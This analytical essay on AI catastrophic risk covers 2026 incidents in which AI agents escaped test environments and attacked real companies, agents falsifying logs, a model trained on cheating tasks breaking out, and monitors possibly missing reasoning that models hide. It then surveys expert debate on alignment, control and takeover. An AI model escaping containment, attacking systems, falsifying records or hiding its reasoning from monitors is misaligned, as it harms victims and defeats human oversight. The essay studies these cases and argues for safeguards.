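| OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert | A clear rule for when to stop | Yes |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning | Extending a monitor already in use | Yes |
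| Anthropic's test machines were online | Checking connections before each test | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real | Training that reliably prevents this | No |

Each break-in required both a model that would attack and an environment that failed to contain it. Fixing either would have prevented the break-in, and the companies knew how to fix the environment.

Better quality control might also have made the models less willing to attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. In April, Anthropic had paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Even after that, reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms.

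### How much known practice companies have adopted

SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety policies of 12 developers. In the March 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already used in the industry would score 51 to 54 percent, depending on the version of the paper.

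The median company could roughly triple its SaferAI score by copying its competitors' policies. Even then, it would lack nearly half of what SaferAI thinks a good policy should contain, some of which may be standard in older industries. The scores cover only written policies, which companies may not follow.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also assesses companies' conduct. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its grades may be severe. It gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very advanced AI. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

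### Promises and pauses under competition

The clearest example of such weakening is Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and, Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race models, too, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused one kind of training on models intended for release for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run for longer. It paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent in training got past a block on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on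 security, privacy and reliability. These pauses show that companies can stop on their own, at least briefly, but most came after their models had caused harm.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

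METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's own models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. This does not contradict Amodei's position, because he asked for a common slowdown, and in the race models a firm has little reason to slow down alone. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to slow the whole industry. It probably included "lawful" because competition law limits what rivals may agree with one another.

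Anthropic has already put one of Amodei's proposals into effect. In October it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes earlier terms under which Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, though it did not.

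Outside reviewers matter because companies otherwise decide for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

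### What governments require

The American government mostly relies on companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

Some laws require developers to take safety measures. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But in July the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. China's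 rules on generative AI mostly concern services offered to the public and the content they produce.

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become. They could narrow the implementation gap by making companies disclose their precautions and follow them, but they would not end the race between companies or between countries.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November and said the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

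The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but the other accounts of the meeting do not mention this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

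Washington's stated reason for not slowing down is competition. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi neither offered to slow down nor gave a reason not to. China did object to new American limits on remote access to advanced chips, announced three days before the meeting. It may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, but that is a guess.

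An incident channel is a modest measure that requires neither country to limit its AI companies, but it could help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's systems and the victim mistook this for a deliberate attack. If the channel is still not working months after the two presidents agreed to it, the countries have yet to implement one of the easiest measures available.

### Incidents that outsiders cannot see

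The public learned of these break-ins partly by chance. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the OpenAI alert that led to its agents. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Companies can disclose only the incidents they find, so the number of published incidents depends on how thoroughly they search their records as well as on how often models misbehave. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

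Companies also decide what investigators may examine and publish. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate and excluded its safeguards and planned repairs from the investigation. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly out of fear that companies would be discouraged from inviting outsiders again.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but readers cannot check the findings without the evidence.

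The two accounts of the Hugging Face attack also appear to conflict. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of at least one action in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, mostly in small trials of the technique. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both could be right if Wijk and colleagues worked from different logs, but confirming OpenAI's account was outside their remit.

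The reports also cannot show whether the missing precautions would work on stronger models. OpenAI's monitor could have caught these agents because they wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read it. GPT-6 Astra already reveals less in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same monitor might catch less of a similar attack by Astra.

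## Expert judgment on whether AI alone lacks a technical solution

Today's precautions may fail on stronger models even when carried out properly, in which case AI might differ in kind from the other three risks. Governments know how to dismantle warheads, vaccinate people and replace coal plants, so if they all agreed tomorrow to end those dangers, engineers and doctors could start work with the tools they have. On this view, agreement would not be enough for superhuman AI, because nobody knows how to align it.

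AI researchers argue that AI risk lacks a technical solution, but tend to take for granted that the other risks have one. CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, states in its textbook that "we don't know how to align superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2026 that we don't know whether people can coexist with such a system. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, says that AI may not leave us decades to respond, as climate change did, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

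### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI, whose treaty proposal appears above, had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone when it said in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It planned to prioritize policy and public communication, and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that the goals a developer sets in training will no longer matter once a system can rewrite itself. They add that engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, and so cannot inspect what a network plans to do.

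Soares has written that he does not consider alignment extraordinarily difficult on purely technical grounds, and compares it to mastering any other scientific field. He is pessimistic because he thinks researchers will probably have to understand general intelligence before they have had much time to work with it, since an early failure could be fatal, and because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, holds a milder view. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the present course will not allow that much time.

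For MIRI, then, the bottleneck is technical but the best remedy is political, because only governments can provide the time.

### Known measures that companies do not use

In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA argued in an online post that the current bottleneck is political will. One of his examples was that Anthropic had accidentally trained its models on their written reasoning more than once. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look good, so that the reasoning no longer works as a warning sign. Developers had long known to avoid this. He also pointed out that more than a year after researchers published a good method for filtering dangerous requests, nobody had packaged it so that smaller companies could easily install it.

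He thinks the will to act is missing because decision-makers have not understood the danger. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1 percent raised human extinction or anything comparable. Yet he concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly, as his think tank's textbook says. He argues that if the world is unwilling to take the easy steps, it will not take the hard ones either.

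Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, once expected the problem to need deep new insights. He now thinks researchers know about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove most of the problem. But he has also become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

Whether that is good news depends on how the 40 measures combine. If each one reduces the danger separately, a company that adopts half of them still gains a good deal. If all of them must work, and each independently has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all 40 do is only 13 percent (0.95⁴⁰). *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's April 2025 plan for this kind of weakness, though it rates the plan the best of any leading company's. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to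 work. If each had an independent 90 percent chance, the plan would have a 43 percent chance of working. Shlegeris seems to have separate safeguards in mind, which are safer than measures that must all work.

It is less clear which AI systems Shlegeris means. Much of Redwood's work is on *control*, or limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Many control methods rely on people or weaker, trusted models to check the stronger model's work. That is a good approach for the systems companies are building now, but it becomes less effective as the gap in ability between the model and its checker grows, as the oversight games in the alignment section showed. Shlegeris and MIRI could therefore both be right if they mean different generations of AI.

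### Alignment as a task without an end

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that alignment is a matter of degree and only partly a technical problem, so institutions would have to keep working at it as systems and their uses change. They reject the idea that it is a scientific puzzle that a large enough project could solve once and for all.

If they are right, asking whether anyone knows how to align AI is a little like asking whether anyone knows how to cure illness. Doctors have no cure for illness in general, yet people live much longer than they used to. AI would then look less unusual, since nuclear safety and public health also need constant upkeep.

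The analogy's weak point is that medicine learns from its failures. Developers learned from the break-ins of 2026 because the damage was limited and investigators could read what the agents had written. MIRI expects that a superhuman system's first serious failure would also be the last. The two views probably differ mainly on whether failures will stay small enough to learn from, which experiments on present models can't settle.

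### What Greenblatt's estimates measure

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, estimates the chance that AI systems seize control from people at different levels of political will to prevent it.

The scenarios range from Plan D to Plan A. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures into practice. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and about 7 percent under Plan A. On those estimates, the agreement would remove 38 of the 45 points, or about 84 percent of the risk.

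Greenblatt later became less optimistic about Plan A. In July 2026 he and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For this scenario, he estimated the risk at about 19 percent under Plan A and still 45 percent under Plan D. By these estimates, the agreement removes 26 points, or 58 percent of the risk under Plan D, and only a nearly ideal version would reduce the risk to 7 percent.

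The definitions also changed slightly. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes Plan D in the new scenario as racing at full speed. Between the extremes, it lists Plan B, which would sabotage China's progress, and Plan C, in which the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* adds that Plan C assumes a responsible leader with rivals 1 to 12 months behind.

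An agreement could lower the risk from 45 to 19 percent either by making companies use methods they already have or by giving researchers ten more years to find new ones. The gap between Plans A and D therefore does not prove that the technology exists and that politics is the bottleneck.

A third estimate, of the risk if every company applied all known methods but nobody slowed down, would separate the effect of those methods from the effect of extra time. If that risk were 25 percent, known methods would account for 20 of the 26 points and extra time for 6. If it were 40 percent, known methods would account for only 5, and the bottleneck would be mainly technical, even though an agreement would still be the best way to relieve it.

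The remaining 19 percent risk of takeover under Plan A presumably combines the chance that the agreement breaks down with the chance that a decade of extra research still isn't enough, since the world does eventually build superintelligence under that plan. The 45 percent risk under Plan D means that today's modest effort has a slightly better than even chance of avoiding takeover, which doesn't fit the idea that alignment is hopeless.

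The gap also does not determine where the next dollar should go. Suppose a strong agreement has a 5 percent chance and the alternative is Plan D. Advocacy that raised that chance to 6 percent would lower the overall risk by 0.26 percentage points, as would research that lowered the risk under Plan D from 45 to about 44.7 percent. Which is cheaper depends on facts that Greenblatt's numbers do not include.

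### Surveys of AI researchers

Few surveys ask about alignment directly. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked how important and how hard this problem was.

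Some 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Respondents rated it more important and more difficult than those in 2016 had, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Perhaps they expected to have time, since their median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047.

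Researchers' judgment that alignment is harder than other problems in AI does not show that nobody knows how to solve it. They compared alignment with other unsolved problems in their field, and were not asked whether any method would work on superhuman systems. Knowing the true reasons for a system's choices would help, but 61 percent of those asked thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know them.

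AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a final sample of 1,580 researchers.

| Question | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |
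| Would feel most optimistic with slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Would feel most optimistic with faster progress | 39% | 34% |
| Median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |

So researchers became more worried but no more supportive of a slowdown. Their support may have grown since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A different sample or wording could explain part of the difference from earlier results.

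Open-ended questions give a different impression. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their main worry, only 3 percent named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent) came up more often, though more than 3 percent worried about controlling or aligning future systems. The two sets of results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name fake videos first because those already exist.

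### The missing tool in each risk

The surveys cover AI alone, so they can't show that it is the only one of the four risks that lacks a technical solution. Comparing what engineers still lack for each risk is a better test.

| Risk | Missing technology | What full agreement could achieve without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A proven way to confirm that a stored warhead is real without revealing its design | States could dismantle their weapons, but would have to trust each other about hidden ones |
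| Pandemics | Vaccines against whole families of viruses, and cheap detection of unfamiliar ones | Safer laboratories, screened DNA orders and shared vaccines, but a new natural virus could still spread for months |
| Climate change | Cheap permanent removal of carbon dioxide, and cheap clean steel, cement and aviation fuel | Emissions close to zero, at a high price in some industries |
| Advanced AI | A way to align, or even test, systems whose work people cannot check | No superhuman AI and no danger from it, but none of its benefits |

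All four risks, not just AI, have gaps in the technology for reducing them, and pandemics come closest to AI. Governments can agree not to build a bomb or an AI system, but no agreement can stop every virus from passing from animals to people. In that respect, the missing pandemic tools matter more than the missing AI ones.

The world could still choose not to build dangerous AI, but that option has serious drawbacks. MIRI concedes that its proposed treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. But people who say the world knows how to end the nuclear danger count abstention as a solution there, so they should count it for AI too. The claim that AI alone lacks a technical solution is much stronger if it is about building superhuman AI safely. Of the four risks, only AI comes from something that governments and companies are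 trying to create for its benefits before anyone knows how to make it safe.

AI also differs from the other three risks in how well people can test solutions. Engineers can weigh the carbon dioxide they remove and test a warhead detector on a mock-up. Vaccine developers have a similar but smaller problem, since they can't run a trial against a virus that doesn't exist yet but can test a vaccine on related viruses. An alignment method for superhuman AI could pass every test on weaker models and still fail on the superhuman one, so it would not meet Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people must be able to judge a technology's effects by uncontroversial criteria.

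### How much the experts' opinions are worth

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction gave a median risk estimate of about 50 percent beforehand, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably already worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which forecasters with strong records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, AI experts at 3 percent and specialists in existential risk at 4.75 percent.

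The larger surveys also have a selection problem. Only 10 percent of those invited answered the 2024 survey, and it probably under-represented staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 when the question was when machines could do every task better than people, and 2098 when it was when they could automate every occupation.

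Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That is a reason to trust his judgment about near-term capabilities, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to confident predictions that AI won't cause extinction. Hinton gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and says in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

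Experts' interests may bias their judgments in different directions. AI researchers' careers depend on the technology, which may make them slow to call it dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Some outsiders suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are. The head of CeSIA told his readers to discount his conclusion, since his think tank does the kind of work he recommends. Shlegeris thinks practical safeguards would help a lot, and his organization, Redwood, designs them. MIRI's 2024 judgment deserves some extra weight because it went against the research MIRI had done for many years, although MIRI's campaign now depends on people believing that alignment is out of reach.

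Averaging the answers would not remove these biases. It would help more to ask experts narrower questions whose answers can later be checked against events, such as whether a particular safeguard, fully applied, will still catch sabotage by the next generation of models.

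## Risks that would remain if AI alignment were solved

If developers learn, as the more hopeful experts expect, to make AI systems of any ability reliably do what their operators intend, those systems would not seize control for purposes of their own, but operators could still use them to harm others. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay divides the dangers of AI into five groups. According to Quartz, the first four are systems acting on their own, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, and economic disruption. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first of these four. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the institutions to handle it.

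### Obeying an operator and serving humanity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a system can be misaligned with its developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole. It can therefore be aligned with one of these but not the others. If a president orders an AI-run police force to arrest the opposition, a system aligned with its operator makes the arrests, while a system aligned with humanity refuses because it gives weight to everyone its actions affect.

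Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that developers will probably build systems that obey their operators, because following instructions is a simpler goal, it lets developers correct their mistakes, and the people who run AI projects somewhat prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), calls for humans to keep enough control over Claude to correct its faults, but it also favours a future with a balance of power roughly like today's. One of its examples of compromised authority is an attempt by Anthropic insiders to bypass the company's official processes.

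Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can properly specify alignment with humanity, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. This is a serious problem for a system meant to settle disputes about taxation or free speech. It matters less for preventing catastrophes, because almost everyone opposes a man-made pandemic, and a system can refuse to help start one without knowing what humanity wants on other subjects.

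| Risk | If every powerful system obeyed its operator | If every powerful system served humanity |
|---|---|---|
| AI seizing control for its own ends | Removed | Removed |
| Deliberate misuse | Remains wherever an operator wants to do harm | Mostly removed |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Remains, and may become easier | Mostly removed |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Remains | Reduced, but competition could still cause some of it |
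| War between states | Remains | Reduced, unless the systems disagree about what humanity needs |

The right-hand column holds only if nobody can get hold of a powerful system without such restraints. That is doubtful as long as developers publish models that anyone can modify. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

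### Deliberate misuse

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a risk that alignment would not remove. A member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and to help release it. This would end in catastrophe only if somebody wanted mass death, a small group could make such a weapon, the AI supplied the skill the group lacked, and society's defences failed.

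The best-supported step in the argument is that some groups have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. One historian reports that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

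An AI company can tell its system to refuse harmful requests, but that may not be enough. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that would normally give up when it meets unfamiliar software. An AI that explains the software and interprets error logs has done nothing forbidden, yet it may have removed the only obstacle to the attack.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that such a weapon exists. Nielsen calls a cheap technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin", and says that nobody yet knows of one. If one exists, defences would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one person in ten million would use it, or about 800 people worldwide. If defences had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each of them, the chance of at least one failure would still be 55 percent (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰). If only ten of them could get an AI system to help, the chance would be 1 percent.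 Restricting access can therefore help as much as improving the defences.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old protection against dictators, their need for other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak the plan, but a leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer face that risk. Someone who trains a system could also give it a secret loyalty that would survive when an army or a ministry adopted it. A few people inside a leading company could keep exclusive access to systems far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anything their opponents had. Any of these people might then stage a coup, or an elected leader might use the same advantages to dismantle the checks on his office.

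Solving alignment would make an AI-enabled coup easier. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power while having few people available to control it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. That risk gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate, and it disappears once AI systems reliably obey.

A concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe, so the argument must also explain why courts, voters, rival companies and other governments would fail to correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies this as the argument's weakest step. The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The United States alone had nuclear weapons in the late 1940s and did not take over the world, and its armed forces have never staged a coup. But people staffed those institutions, and Davidson and colleagues expect that to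 change. The main question is how much of an army or a government a group could automate before others noticed, and whether they could still stop it by then.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the most capable systems. Finding a well-hidden loyalty is partly a technical problem, while sharing access is a political problem because the people who control these systems would have to give up their advantage.

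### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI disobeying or anyone plotting. It argues that economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants.

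If AI works better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. States face similar pressure from their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those who do not prioritize gaining power will lose influence to those who do, which could cause a catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. As people earn less and matter less to the state, politicians have less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits. In the worst case, people can no longer get the land, energy and food they need to live.

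People could grow richer for a long time while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose human incomes grow by 2 percent a year while the whole economy, mostly run by AI, grows by 10 percent. After 30 years people are 1.8 times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

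The weakest step is the claim that people who lose their economic usefulness would also lose political power. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, whose governments need little tax from their citizens and often ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners in many countries have a lot of political influence without working. Still, all these states need people to run them, so there is no precedent for a state that doesn't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade or two, institutions would have time to adapt.

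Experiments give limited support to the idea that AI models that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built small organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies began with perfectly aligned agents. Lower ethical scores in a simulated business are also far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

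### War between states that command aligned AI

States could also go to war over AI or use it to fight. Herd considers a world where AI systems obey their operators and can improve themselves. The first government or company to have such a system could stop all others from building their own, but it would probably need sabotage and worldwide surveillance, and the attempt could start a nuclear war. If it doesn't try, more and more parties will acquire such systems, and any of them could order its AI to hide, build up strength in secret and attack. Herd believes whoever attacks first will probably win, so each party has a reason to attack before the others do.

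This argument depends heavily on the number of parties. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be 36 percent with nine parties and 92 percent with 50. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that an additional armed party never deters the others. One reader replied to Herd that more participants could strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face all the rest.

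The weakest step in Herd's argument is the claim that striking first gives an advantage. Another reader doubted that this is true outside biology. A third saw a tension in the argument, because if a first strike reliably wins, the first party to have such an AI could easily have stopped the others. Herd answered that a strike could succeed but kill so many people that decent governments would put it off until a worse government acted. After reading the replies, Herd concluded that the world could survive a handful of governments with such AIs for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs devise ways of cooperating that nobody has thought of.

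### Nielsen on the power of the systems

Nielsen argues that the danger comes from the power AI provides, and that whether people or machines control it is secondary. Anyone who understands nature well enough to cure diseases also understands it well enough to cause them, and quantum mechanics led both to much of modern medicine and to nuclear weapons. He also argues that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold. Armies and some open-source groups will reject the restrictions that consumer companies accept. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones, and the world to remain at risk even if aligned systems exist.

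He also argues that alignment work can hasten the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, which drew enormous sums into the race for more capable AI. This fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved in tests. A better alignment method might have put a more capable model on the market sooner. In the race models, too, firms that keep pace with safety research respond to any gain in safety by developing AI faster.

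If solving alignment makes other dangers worse, its effect on total risk depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other dangers have a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent, so solving alignment reduces it unless the risk from the other dangers rises to at least 28 percent. But if misaligned AI had only a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 11.8 percent, and raising the risk from the other dangers from 10 to 12 percent would outweigh the gain.

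Nielsen says that companies will always pay for alignment research because it helps them sell their products, so people who care about safety should work on governance instead. This is a reasonable argument about where one more person is useful. But if the companies would have done the research anyway, an individual researcher has hardly sped anything up, which makes it harder to defend Nielsen's belief that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and says he hopes he is wrong.

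### Casper's nuclear comparison

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper calls the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" virtually solved, because reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. Casper attributes the remaining danger of nuclear war to institutions, and argues that AI alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe arose from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible.

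The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a technology can obey its operators and still be dangerous. It gives less support to the claim that technical work matters little, because making nuclear weapons obedient took decades of engineering, and a single switch may have prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina in 1961. The people who control nuclear weapons have also avoided using them in war since 1945, so a dangerous technology that obeys its operators need not lead to catastrophe, at least when few states possess it.

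A commenter on Casper's essay compared alignment research with the invention of high-security biology laboratories, which was worthwhile even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in less secure ones. The commenter argued that the world needs some people to design safe methods and others to make sure everyone uses them. Casper replied that alignment solutions are welcome but get more attention than their usefulness justifies, and that existing methods are probably good enough. The break-ins of 2026 count against the claim that existing methods are good enough, since one of Anthropic's models knowingly attacked a real company. But they also support Casper's view that disasters rarely happen to people who follow the best available practice, because both companies had omitted precautions they knew about.

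### How aligned AI could help

Another commenter argued that systems much more competent than people would change the whole problem, since greater intelligence can solve most coordination failures. Even simpler alignment, in which a system obeys its operator, could help in several ways.

Aligned AI could strengthen defence by finding software flaws before attackers do, designing vaccines, and recognising disguised orders for dangerous DNA. Attackers would have similar help, so much depends on whether defenders get the new systems first and how quickly they can act on the results. A hospital, for example, may take months to patch a flaw that an AI system can find in seconds.

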